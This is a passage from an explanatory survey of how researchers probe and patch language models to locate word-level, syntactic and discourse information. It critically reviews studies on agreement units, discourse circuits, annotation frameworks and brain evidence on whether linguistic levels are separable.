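Two probes might both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy. If the first gets 60% on the control task, its selectivity is 35 points. If the second, a bigger network, gets 92%, its selectivity is 3 points, and its 95% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Researchers therefore usually answer the objection by using simple probes and reporting selectivity. Serikov and colleagues chose a linear classifier for this reason.

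Li and Subramani also ran control tasks. Selectivity, which has a maximum of 1, was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. They conclude that models memorise lemmas but learn general rules for inflection. A simpler explanation for the lemma result is that a lemma is nearly as arbitrary a label as a random number, since nothing about the word "canteen" follows from how other words work. The lemma task is therefore almost the same as its control, and one would expect near-zero selectivity whatever the model does.

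The check is also harder to apply to discourse. It relies on each word recurring with the same random label, but a given pair of sentences usually occurs only once. Probing for contrast between sentences therefore requires a different control.

A second objection is that a probe may predict the label from word identity. "The" is always a determiner and "offices" is always plural, so a probe can label them correctly without any information about sentence structure. Similarly, when a text contains a connective such as "but", a probe on that word's vector can predict the discourse label "contrast" from the word alone. This is a particular problem for multi-level analysis, because probes named for three different levels might all be detecting word identity.

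Researchers can guard against the lexical confound by testing the probe on words that were absent from its training data, or by using contrasts with no connective. The expected-layer formula also offers some protection, since it counts only improvements over the starting vectors, which already identify each word. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) extended this idea with conditional probing, which gives the probe both the starting vector and the hidden state and credits the layer only with what it adds. With this method, part-of-speech information can appear in later layers than people had assumed, so the confound can change the order of tasks as well as inflate the scores.

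*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether the final layer of 25 models, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The procedure includes a step to keep token identity from driving the result. It also takes hidden states at the token where the error becomes clear and at the token just before. In "The canteens is", the error becomes clear at "is". If a probe could already tell this sentence from "The canteen is" at the noun, it would be detecting the plural, not the error.

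The last objection, that a model may carry information it does not use, is the most serious because better probes do not remove it. Belinkov and Glass describe this happening with tense in translation models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found a similar gap in recent language models, where success at probing for syntax does not explain how well the models do on targeted tests of syntax. The models may still use what the probes find. If every model encodes more than enough syntax, differences in their probe scores would not predict their test results, even if each model depended on that information. But a high probe score cannot replace a test of behaviour.

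One reply is to alter the hidden state along the direction that the probe found. Li and Subramani did this for inflection and shifted the probe's predictions by 0.9 to 1.0 on average, close to a complete switch. As they acknowledge, they measured the effect on the probe and not on the text that the model produced. Their experiment shows that the direction controls the probe's predictions, but testing whether it also controls the model's text would require measuring that text after the intervention.

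### What an order by layer shows

With these qualifications, the layer studies support the limited conclusion that in BERT, and apparently in many later models, the information needed for parts of speech becomes easy to decode at a shallower layer, on average, than the information needed for coreference. This rules out an account in which all linguistic information appears at once. It also suggests where to start looking for a given property.

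The expected layer measures where a probe's score improves, but the information can remain in the hidden state well past that layer, as inflection does. The order of expected layers shows roughly where each kind of information becomes readable, but it does not divide the network into a grammar section and a discourse section or show how the different kinds of information share one vector.

A joint analysis would have to divide up the model's hidden vector, and probes leave most of it unassigned. A linear probe for singular and plural reads a single direction. In BERT Base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, Li and Subramani needed 446 directions to account for 90% of the variation in the last layer. Adding more probes would cover more directions, but their training doesn't require the parts to add up to the original vector.

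Looking for the directions with the most variation would not work either. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation, yet probes decode inflection well. A decomposition could therefore reproduce nearly all the variation in that layer and miss the grammatical information.

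## Intervention studies of syntax and discourse

To test whether a model uses the information that probes find, researchers change its activations and measure the effect on its output. This method is new for discourse. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) could cite only one earlier study, *Discursive Circuits*, that had looked for a discourse circuit in a transformer.

### Activation patching on a minimal pair

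Take two prompts that differ in one word:

- The canteen near the offices
- The canteens near the offices

A model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". Everything else in the prompts is the same, so any difference between the two runs comes from the number of the subject. Activation patching traces that difference through the network:

1. Run the model on the plural prompt and save its activations.
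2. Run it on the singular prompt and record how far "is" leads "are". The usual measure is the difference between their raw scores, or logits.
3. Run the singular prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at "offices", with its value from the plural run.
4. Record the lead again.

The effect of the activation e is the change in the lead L on prompt x:

effect(e) = L(x, with e replaced by e′) − L(x)

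where e′ is the value from the other run. If "is" leads by 4 before the patch and by 1.5 after it, the effect is −2.5, and a good part of the decision depends on that head. Researchers can patch a neuron, a head or a whole layer. They can also patch an edge, which is the connection from one component's output to the input of a later component. To build a circuit, they rank the edges by the size of their effects and keep the strongest.

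The drawback is that measuring each effect takes a separate run. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the total on the order of n × k runs for n pairs of prompts and k components, so 32 pairs and 100,000 edges would take about 3.2 million runs. In the largest models, k can reach billions, according to *AtP* (2024).

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of L, meaning how fast the lead would change if that activation moved slightly:

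effect(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give e and e′ for every component. A single backward pass then gives ∂L/∂e for all of them, using the same calculation that computes gradients during training.

This is a first-order approximation, which extends a straight line from the starting point even if the curve bends. Suppose the head's output is a single number that goes from 2 in the singular run to 5 in the plural run, and the slope at 2 is −1.5. The estimated effect is 3 × −1.5 = −4.5, but if the curve flattens out after 2, the true effect might be only −2.5.

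Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared attribution patching's estimated effects with exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. Yet on two of three tasks, attribution patching recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching. A rough ranking of edges seems to be enough to find most of the important ones, although the hand-found circuits are imperfect. Syed and colleagues recommend running attribution patching first, then exact patching on the edges that remain.

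Two papers suggest that attribution patching's errors are manageable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a large quadratic term, which one extra calculation can estimate, and a smaller remainder. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so measuring those four exactly removes much of it.

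*Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while attribution patching took less than ten seconds.

### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have a circuit, they need to know how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces. *Discursive Circuits* uses the prompts about Bob. The model processes "Bob is hungry, but", and the experimenter copies in activations from the run on "Bob is hungry, so", one edge after another, until the model prefers "he goes to the canteen". Normalised faithfulness divides the lead of that ending after patching by its lead in the full model on the "so" prompt:

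faithfulness = L(patched) / L(full)

Bhattacharyya and Wein instead measure how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes:

share of gap closed = (L(patched) − L(unpatched)) / (L(full) − L(unpatched))

With invented numbers, where the ending leads by 4 on the "so" prompt and trails by 5 on the "but" prompt:

| Edges patched | Lead of "he goes to the canteen" | Faithfulness | Share of gap closed |
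|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −125% | 0% |
| 50 | −1 | −25% | 44% |
| 200 | 3.6 | 90% | 96% |
| All | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The model still gives the wrong answer after 50 edges. This is clear from faithfulness but not from the other measure, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

### Syntax: do different kinds of agreement share units?

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, from GPT2-XL to Mistral-7B. Their method comes from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions that respond to faces by comparing the brain's responses to faces and to other objects. For each of the 67 phenomena in *BLiMP*, they ran the model on the minimal pairs and recorded the value of every unit (one number in a hidden state) at the last token. They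 then kept the 1% of units whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

The selection is reliable. When the sentences for a phenomenon were split in half and the search was repeated on each half, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, whereas two random sets would overlap by about 1%.

They then compared the sets across phenomena:

| Comparison | Average overlap |
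|---|---|
| Two determiner-noun tests ("this canteen" / "these canteen") | 69% |
| Two subject-verb tests | 40% |
| Two anaphor tests ("girls … themselves" / "girls … herself") | 23% |
| Different kinds of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other syntax | 6–8% |

The three kinds of agreement form a group, since they share two to three times as many units with each other as with the rest of syntax. But the phrase "the same units" in the title overstates the overlap, because about four in five units differ from one kind of agreement to another. No unit in any model belonged to the sets for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general-purpose syntax module.

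A control experiment complicates the syntactic interpretation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. They take this as evidence that the agreement units are mainly syntactic, because different kinds of agreement overlap more with each other. But 13% is only just below the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement, and well above the 6–8% overlap between agreement and other syntactic phenomena. The agreement units may therefore respond partly to unexpected words, whether or not the words are ungrammatical.

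Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested causality by ablation, setting units to zero, and did no patching. Removing a phenomenon's own units lowered accuracy on held-out sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for random units. The drop from removing a phenomenon's own units ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. The gap between own and random units also depends on the ablation method. The drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points when units were set to an average value instead of zero, and 15.2 and 12.7 when 5% of units were removed. More importantly, they tested each ablation on the same phenomenon whose units they had removed. They did not remove the units that two kinds of agreement share and check whether accuracy fell on both, so the causal evidence does not extend to the claim in the paper's title. They acknowledge this and call their analyses primarily correlational.

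Other studies of syntax replace activations with values from a second run. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching to look for layers and attention heads that different constructions share, and reports that amplifying them improves the model's judgments of which sentences are acceptable. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports shared mechanisms across fifteen languages for each of three phenomena, including subject-verb agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found much less sharing in Gemma, where agreement units overlapped by 10% between English and Russian and by 2% between English and Chinese. The results may be compatible, because the later study intervenes on subspaces, which are combinations of many units, and two languages could use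 the same combination even if few individual units stand out in both. The Chinese tests in Gemma also covered different kinds of agreement, such as the match between a noun and its classifier.

All three are single-level studies.

### Discourse: the completion task

*Discursive Circuits*, by Yisong Miao and Min-Yen Kan, turns discourse relations into a task that suits patching. The model chooses between two endings for "Bob is hungry", and only the connective differs between the two runs.

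They started from clause pairs that linguists had labelled, in collections that follow three theories of discourse: the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) and Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT). Each of the 13 relations they took from PDTB has one fixed connective, such as "so" for results, and five connectives that signal a different relation. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, wrote an ending to fit each of those five. This produced 27,754 instances, including 11,843 from PDTB. One of the two researchers checked a sample of 40 and found them all valid.

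Miao and Kan applied attribution patching to GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. They used 32 instances per relation, ranked the edges by average effect, and repeated this five times with different samples. For most relations, about 200 edges, or 0.2% of the model's connections, were enough to reach around 90% faithfulness.

They compared these circuits with two baselines. The first, random sets of up to 200 edges, had almost no faithfulness. The second was the circuit for indirect object identification, a standard test in which a model reads "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" and should answer "John". Its faithfulness levelled off at about 50%. It matched or beat the discourse circuits on two relations, Conjunction ("and") and Equivalence ("in other words"). The discourse circuits did better on the other relations, so they capture something beyond the ability to pick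 the right name.

### Transfer between relations and theories

The theories disagree about which relations exist, so Miao and Kan matched each RST and SDRT relation to its nearest PDTB counterpart and applied the PDTB circuit. With about 200 edges, this circuit performed nearly as well as one found on the new data. SDRT was the hardest case, where faithfulness was only 50% after 100 edges. The SDRT texts are chat messages between players of a board game, and the PDTB circuits failed on examples like "yay!!!!!" followed by "because" and "I don't care who wins now".

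Miao and Kan suggest that language models may have a shared representation of discourse relations, but their design does not rule out a circuit that merely carries the identity of the connective to the output. The matching between SDRT and PDTB relations also determined the connectives, so an SDRT "Explanation" appears with "because", just like a PDTB "Reason". Such a circuit would transfer just as well, since the connectives stayed the same when the texts and annotations changed.

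Any two of the 13 PDTB circuits share 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges, but the number they share is uncorrelated with how well one circuit works for the other's relation (r = −0.007). The shared edges might represent discourse in general or handle the task format, which is the same for every relation (read a connective, compare two endings, and choose one).

### Three limits on the discourse result

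GPT-2 medium could not do the task without training. Miao and Kan first taught it the format, after which it chose correctly in 46% of original cases and 58% of altered ones, close to guessing. It reached 80% in both only after further training on the completion task itself, with separate PDTB data. The circuits therefore come from a model that had just learned this task. Training may have brought out an understanding of discourse that GPT-2 already had, or taught it a shortcut. Comparing circuits from before and after training would not show which happened, because the untrained model has no successful behaviour to explain.

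Even a score of 80% is modest when chance is 50%. A model that answered 60% of cases correctly and chose at random on the rest would get the same score. Faithfulness is measured relative to the full model, so a circuit with 90% faithfulness reproduces most of the full model's imperfect performance, including its mistakes.

The most serious limitation is that the model only has to choose between two given endings. This is easier than producing one, and a crude association between "but" and negative words may be enough. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini make this more likely, because they asked it to use negation or a contrastive signal when writing endings for comparison relations. A model could then learn to pair "however" with whichever ending contains "not". A small check with 65 human-written endings gave similar curves, but one of the experimenters wrote them, and the check did not remove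 such cues.

The finding that a small set of edges controls the choice holds despite these limits, but it remains unclear how much the choice depends on discourse.

### Causation and antithesis

Bhattacharyya and Wein avoid the extra training and make the shortcut harder. They used two larger models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in the versions already tuned to follow instructions. The model fills a gap with "able" or "unable":

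- John studied hard, so he was *able* to pass the exam.
- John studied hard, yet he was *unable* to pass the exam.

If all the sentences followed this pattern, a model could simply map "so" to "able" and "yet" to "unable". The data therefore include first clauses that reverse the mapping, such as "She breaks rules, so she was *unable* to join the team", and negated clauses that reverse it again. Without worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80, where 1 is perfect. LLaMA could not score this high using the connective alone, so it must combine the connective with the content of the first clause. However, the test set has only 30 examples, which the researchers checked by hand.

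They then patched LLaMA at the connective ("so" or "yet") and at the last token. At the connective, replacing attention outputs in early and middle layers could change the answer. At the last token, replacing a whole layer's output changed the answer later, at around layer 15 of 32. They conclude that the model processes the relation at the connective, determines the answer at the end of the prompt in the middle layers, and mostly passes it on through the later layers.

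They also say that patching the higher layers cannot reverse the decision. That makes sense for attention outputs, since each is only one of many additions to the hidden state, but it cannot be true of the complete hidden state at the last token. The model computes its answer only from the final version of that state, so copying the whole state from the other run must also copy that run's answer.

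Their circuit results are a reason for caution about any single list of edges, because the edges depended more on the layout of the prompt than on the kind of verb. When they added worked examples to the prompt, 51% of the top 1,000 edges stayed the same, and only 34% did for clauses with negative verbs. When they switched between positive and negative verbs within one prompt format, 61% stayed the same with no examples and 79% with two. Attention in layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 also tended to push towards "unable" regardless of the sentence, which is a word preference unrelated to causation.

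### Why patching favours short, local phenomena

Patching works best when two inputs differ in only one respect. Adding one letter makes "canteen" plural, and changing one word can turn a consequence into a contrast. But changing the topic of an article, or whether its last paragraph answers a question from the first, means rewriting much of the text. The two runs would then differ in hundreds of words, and the patch would transfer all of those differences. A patch at one position also needs a counterpart in the other run, so Bhattacharyya and Wein required both sentences of a pair to have the same number of words.

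The output also has to be short, so that the effect of an intervention can be expressed as one number. For subject-verb agreement, that number can be the model's score for "is" minus its score for "are". The effect of a discourse relation may be spread over a whole paragraph, and there is no agreed way to reduce a paragraph to one number. Both discourse studies therefore gave the model two fixed answers to choose between, which made the effect measurable but also made the task more like a vocabulary test.

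The computation required depends on how precisely one wants to locate an effect. Most automatic methods treat an edge as equally relevant everywhere in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. An edge that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another sums to zero and looks unimportant, and an edge with a small effect at every word can outrank one that is decisive at a single word. In GPT-2 small, allowing positive and negative scores to cancel changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 4% when using a different sample of prompts. *Discursive Circuits* names edges without positions, so its results don't show whether an edge matters at "but" or at the end of the prompt.

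Keeping positions separate is expensive because an attention head connects each token to itself and to every earlier one. A text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 such pairs:

- 12 tokens: 78 pairs per head
- 1,200 tokens: 720,600 pairs per head

The text is a hundred times longer but has more than 9,000 times as many pairs. Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each pair but still has to score them all. Memory is a constraint even without positions. With a small model and prompts of a few dozen words, Miao and Kan still had to process one example at a time on 48-gigabyte graphics cards.

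Averaging over examples also requires aligning them, since the tenth token of one text rarely plays the same role as the tenth token of another. Haklay and colleagues use schemas to divide every example into labelled stretches, so that "War" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject, and then add up the scores within each stretch. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, devised and applied the schemas, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas designed by people. But every example must contain the same stretches in the same order. Clause pairs would easily meet that condition, since each has a first clause, a connective and a second clause, but essays would not. Attribution graphs avoid the need for alignment by tracing one prompt at a time, but they therefore provide no average over examples.

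Patching can be applied to any contrast that a researcher can write as a minimal pair, so it is not limited to syntax. However, minimal pairs are much easier to write for a verb ending than for the structure of an argument.

### Do the discourse circuits show how levels interact?

Miao and Kan also used short prompts to find circuits for antonymy, synonymy, negation, modality (words like "could" and "should") and coreference, then counted the edges each shared with their discourse circuits. The modality circuit shared the most edges on average and the coreference circuit the fewest, though coreference was relatively prominent in relations where one clause expands on another. The object-identification circuit shared only about 20 edges.

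In the lower layers, every edge of the discourse circuits also belonged to a feature circuit. Edges found only in the discourse circuits ran mainly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20. Miao and Kan conclude that lower layers capture features such as word meaning and coreference, while discourse emerges in higher layers. Probing studies had suggested broadly the same order.

This finding about layers is weaker than it looks. An edge counts as "discourse only" if it is absent from the five feature circuits, so testing a sixth feature could reclassify some of these edges. Miao and Kan call the analysis preliminary and not exhaustive. Some of the feature prompts also contain discourse connectives. One negation prompt is "He expected an easy task, but it was", with "not" as the answer, and one coreference prompt ends in "because". If the negation circuit overlaps with the circuit for contrast, the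 shared edges may be those that process "but". The layer order also doesn't hold for all of syntax, since Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the units for subject-verb agreement concentrated in the final layers.

Counting shared edges is a side-by-side analysis, though a better one than most, because every edge on either list has an estimated causal effect. But two tasks can use the same edge for different purposes. A cross-level analysis would disable the negation circuit while the model chooses between endings. It would then check whether performance drops more on contrast than on time relations, and whether the drop on contrast is larger than the drop from disabling an equal number of other edges in the same circuit.

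The main patching experiments come closer to cross-level analysis than the breakdown by feature does. Bhattacharyya and Wein leave "yet" in the text but replace its activation with the one from "so", and the model's answer changes from "unable" to "able". They have thus changed something internal that bears on the discourse relation and measured its effect on word choice. However, the activation at "yet" also encodes which word it is. Patching in activations from other connectives would help to separate the effect of the word from that of the relation. If the relation drives the answer, the activation from "but" should leave it unchanged, since "but" also marks a contrast, and the activation from "therefore" should have the same effect as the one from "so".

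## Obstacles to joining the levels in one analysis

Bhattacharyya and Wein replaced the activation at "yet" with the one at "so", which swapped the word and the discourse relation together. Problems like this raise the question of whether one analysis can join the levels. Some of the five obstacles are practical, and enough labelled text, computing power and care would remove them. The rest are obstacles of principle and would remain.

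### Units of different sizes

A part of speech describes one word, agreement relates two words, a contrast relates two clauses, and a topic describes a whole document. But the model has one hidden state per token, so researchers pool hidden states to get a vector for anything longer. They usually average them, take the last one, or take the maximum in each dimension.

The choice of rule can decide the result. Take the clause "but the canteen is closed", with one token per word, and follow two numbers in the hidden state. The values are invented:

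| | but | the | canteen | is | closed | Average | Last | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Number B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A responds to the connective, while B stays steady. A and B look equally strong when averaged across tokens, A disappears when only the last token counts, and A is five times as strong as B under the third rule.

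Longer texts make the problem worse. In an article of 500 tokens, averaging divides a response at a single token by 500 but leaves a steady value unchanged. It also reduces noise by a factor of √500, or about 22, if the noise is independent from token to token. Probing for topic with averages is therefore easier than probing for word class with single tokens, whatever the model represents.

Each token's hidden state also carries information about its context, so researchers can label every token at every level instead of pooling tokens into larger units. For example, "closed" would be labelled as an adjective, as describing "canteen", as part of the second half of a contrast and, if the article is about food, with that topic. However, if an article has 500 tokens, they all share a topic label and count as roughly one example for topics. Training and test tokens must also come from different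 articles, because otherwise the probe may predict the topic by identifying the article. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at "hungry" cannot depend on the later "but", so the discourse label should start only at "but".

These are practical matters. Where pooling is unavoidable, repeating the analysis under a second rule will show whether the finding depends on the first.

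### Scores on different scales

Probe accuracies on different tasks can't be compared directly, because some tasks are easier to guess than others. If one probe identifies word classes with 95% accuracy and another identifies topics with 50%, we can't conclude from this alone that the model represents word classes better.

One way to allow for this is to measure information in bits. The uncertainty of a label Y before anyone looks at the hidden state is its entropy:

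H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The probe's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Subtracting the average loss from the entropy gives the information gained:

information gained = H(Y) − average loss

In an invented example, the first probe separates nouns from verbs in a sample that is 80% nouns. It always gives its choice a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time. The second probe distinguishes among 16 equally common topics. It gives 50% to its first choice and 12.5% to each of four others, and these probabilities are also accurate.

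| | Word class | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy of always guessing one common label | 80% | 6.25% |
| Entropy of the label | 0.722 bits | 4 bits |
| Average loss | 0.286 bits | 2 bits |
| Information gained | 0.436 bits | 2 bits |
| Share of the entropy removed | 60% | 50% |

Word classes score higher on accuracy and on the share of entropy removed, while topics score higher on bits and are further above chance. Counting bits per article puts word classes ahead, because an article with 200 nouns and verbs would yield up to 87 bits about word class and only 2 about topic.

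Measuring in bits also leaves unclear what "better represented" means. A hidden state is computed from the text, so it cannot contain more information about a label than the text does, and an early layer that preserves every word preserves most of the information about the topic. A probe measures how much of this information a particular kind of classifier can extract. The problem also arises within a single level. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan normalised their faithfulness scores because raw scores differed between discourse relations.

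The model's loss on next-token prediction is a better common scale. Researchers could remove the information about grammatical number, then the information about topic, and measure how much each removal raises the loss. If the first raises it by 0.02 bits per token and the second by 0.05, the two figures are in the same unit and come from the same text. However, they measure how much the model uses each kind of information rather than how much of it the model contains.

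Ranking levels by how well a model represents them is difficult in principle, because the ranking depends on the choice of measure, and nothing in the model determines that choice. A joint analysis does not need such a ranking. Comparing how much the model relies on each level is difficult only in practice.

### Rival accounts of discourse

A probe for discourse needs labels, and the theories that supply them disagree about what a discourse is made of. Consider a three-clause text: (1) Bob is hungry, (2) but the canteen is closed. (3) So he goes home. In simplified form, the three frameworks behind *Discursive Circuits* would treat it as follows:

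- PDTB starts from the connectives. "But" links clauses 1 and 2, "so" links 3 to what comes before, and these are two separate records.
- RST requires one tree for the whole text. Clauses 1 and 2 form a unit, which then combines with clause 3. In most relations the annotator also decides which part is central, the nucleus, and which supports it, the satellite.
- SDRT builds a graph, so a clause can attach to more than one earlier clause or group of clauses.

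A *Wall Street Journal* article about Costa Rica's debt, annotated under both PDTB and RST, shows the differences. One sentence begins "Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady called the agreement" and continues with his praise for it. *Automatic Alignment of Discourse Relations of Different Discourse Annotation Frameworks* (2024) points out that the PDTB annotation skips "Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady called" because those words contribute nothing to the relation, whereas an RST tree has to include them. The PDTB annotators recorded three independent relations in the passage and made no claim about any larger structure.

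Demberg, Torabi Asr and Scholman (2017), in *How compatible are our discourse annotation frameworks?*, compared the two frameworks on 385 articles from the same newspaper. They also collected the published agreement between annotators within each framework:

| Agreement on | PDTB | RST |
|---|---|---|
| Where the segments begin and end | 90.2% with a connective, 85.1% without | 86.8% |
| Which part is the nucleus | Not annotated | 80.7% |
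| The relation | 94% for 4 broad classes, 84% for types, 80% for subtypes | 72% |

These figures are respectable, but the columns are not directly comparable. The PDTB figures are raw percentages, which include chance agreement, while the RST figures are corrected for it. Agreement between the frameworks is lower. Demberg and colleagues could confidently match 76% of the PDTB relations to an RST relation. Most of the remaining relations differed in more than the label. In one paragraph, PDTB annotators saw two segments as the result of an earlier event, while RST annotators grouped the same segments differently and saw a list of opinions.

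RST and PDTB annotators agreed reasonably well on the matched relations with a connective and poorly on those without one. Of the 991 relations without a connective that RST annotators labelled as additional elaboration, PDTB annotators labelled 168 as causes and 73 as contrasts. The instructions probably explain much of this disagreement. PDTB annotators first insert a connective that would fit, which pushes them towards a specific relation, while RST annotators ask what the writer was trying to achieve.

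The result for "but" matters most here. Linguists distinguish a contrast ("Dylan used to live in Washington DC, but now he lives in Baltimore") from a concession, where the second clause denies an expectation raised by the first ("Dylan lives in Baltimore, but he works in Washington DC"). Where RST annotators marked a concession and there was a connective, PDTB annotators chose contrast 101 times and concession 53 times. Demberg and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

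κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For "but", "although" and "however", κ was below 0.1, where 0 is chance level. Yet *Discursive Circuits* has one circuit for a concession relation and another for a contrast relation, two of its 13 PDTB relations. The circuits may differ because the model distinguishes the two relations, or because one relation was paired with "however" and the other with "by comparison".

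Defenders of discourse probing can point out that syntax also has competing theories, yet researchers still probe for it. Much of the disagreement also concerns only fine distinctions. According to *Towards Unification of Discourse Annotation Frameworks* (2022), Scheffler and Stede found that most PDTB connectives in a German corpus corresponded to exactly one RST relation. Broad classes are safer still, and using them may sacrifice little. When Miao and Kan merged their circuits into one per broad class, the merged circuits matched the specific ones once they had about 300 edges.

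More careful annotation would not produce a single answer, however, because the frameworks label partly different properties of the text. A sentence can give an example of a claim and also be evidence for it. Demberg and colleagues cite a corpus of spoken English in which Rehbein and colleagues fixed the segments first and then labelled them under PDTB and a second scheme. About 30% of the relations labelled as examples, specifications or restatements under PDTB were labelled as causal under the second scheme.

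The lack of a single ground truth for discourse is therefore a conceptual obstacle, but a limited one, because a study can name the framework it uses and repeat the analysis with labels from another. Repeating the analysis is harder for SDRT. Benamara and Taboada proposed 26 relations to unify RST and SDRT, but they had no text annotated in both, so they could only compare definitions and overall frequencies.

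### Are the levels separable at all?

If every linguistic form combines levels as "but" does, an analysis that assigns parts of a model to different levels may depend on boundaries that don't exist.

Linguists have argued for decades about whether speakers know words separately from the rules for combining them. The modular view, associated with Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, holds that they do. The classic evidence is nonsense sentences such as "The blick florped the daxes". Readers can tell who did something to whom without knowing any of the nouns or verbs.

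Supporters of construction grammar deny that there is a sharp boundary between words and sentence patterns. They observe that many rules apply only to particular words. English speakers say "She gave the museum a painting", but most would balk at "She donated the museum a painting", although the verbs mean nearly the same thing. Some patterns, such as "the bigger, the better", also have a meaning of their own. On this view, speakers store words and sentence patterns together, and the two differ only in degree.

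Neuroscientists have looked for the boundary between syntax and word meaning in the brain. In *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings*, Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020) scanned 49 people in three experiments that earlier researchers had used to argue for a separate syntax region. They first located the language regions in each participant, since their positions vary from person to person. In one experiment, participants read ten-word sentences in which a verb was normal, had the wrong meaning for its context, had the wrong grammatical ending, or appeared in a different font. Another compared responses to a second sentence when only the words changed and when only the structure changed. In the third, participants judged whether two such sentences meant the same thing.

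All the language regions responded to both words and syntax. None responded more strongly to syntax, and some responded more strongly to word meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax* describes consistent evidence from studies of patients with aphasia, in which damage to any part of the language network led to similar difficulties with syntax.

Other experiments do find a difference. *Lists with and without Syntax* (Law and Pylkkänen, 2021) compared the same three nouns in a sentence ("The eccentric man hoarded lamps, dolls, guitars…") and in a longer list of unrelated nouns. It recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, which gives much finer timing than a scanner. Activity was higher in the sentences at around 250–300 milliseconds. The three nouns were identical and adjacent nouns didn't form phrases, so sentence structure is a plausible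 cause. But readers also learn from the sentence that somebody hoarded these objects, so the design reduces the influence of meaning without eliminating it.

The best-known evidence for an ordering in the brain concerns length of text. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) played people a story in its original order and in scrambled versions to find each region's temporal receptive window, which is how far back input can still affect the region's response. If a region integrates whole paragraphs, its response should no longer be similar across listeners when the words are shuffled.

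*A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* describes how early auditory regions responded consistently across listeners no matter how much a story was scrambled, while higher regions did so only when paragraphs stayed intact. *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents* reports that the units in these studies lasted roughly 1 second for words, 8 seconds for sentences and 38 seconds for paragraphs.

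A receptive window measures span, not linguistic level, so this ordering shouldn't be read as a map of lexical, syntactic and discourse regions. The ordering also seems to run across the brain as a whole rather than within the language network. In *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, Blank and Fedorenko (2020) used the same kind of story after locating each listener's language regions, and found no evidence of such differences.

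In *Neural populations in the language network*, Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024) took finer measurements with electrodes inside the skull and found that groups of neurons within the language network do differ in their windows, which averaged about one, four and six words. According to MIT News' *Scientists find neurons process language on different timescales*, the groups with the shortest window were mostly in the posterior temporal lobe, while the others were spread more evenly. The laboratory had not yet determined whether the short windows serve word meaning and the long ones syntax.

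A region that looks uniform in a brain scan can contain distinct populations of neurons, because each point in the image averages over a great many of them. Finding two processes in the same region therefore does not settle whether they can be separated, although finding them in different regions suggests that they can. In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, models trained only on semantic features and models trained only on syntactic features both matched activity across a wide network, though the balance between the two varied by region. Researchers can record every unit of a language model, so they can look for separation in finer detail than any brain study can. They might still find none, and brains and transformers may not be organised alike.

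For language models, much depends on whether an experimenter can vary one level and hold the others still. With "but" this is half possible, since replacing it with "yet" changes the word and keeps the relation. Going the other way requires one word that signals two relations, and "while" does this:

- Bob waited while the canteen was closed. (time)
- Bob is hungry, while Ann is full. (contrast)

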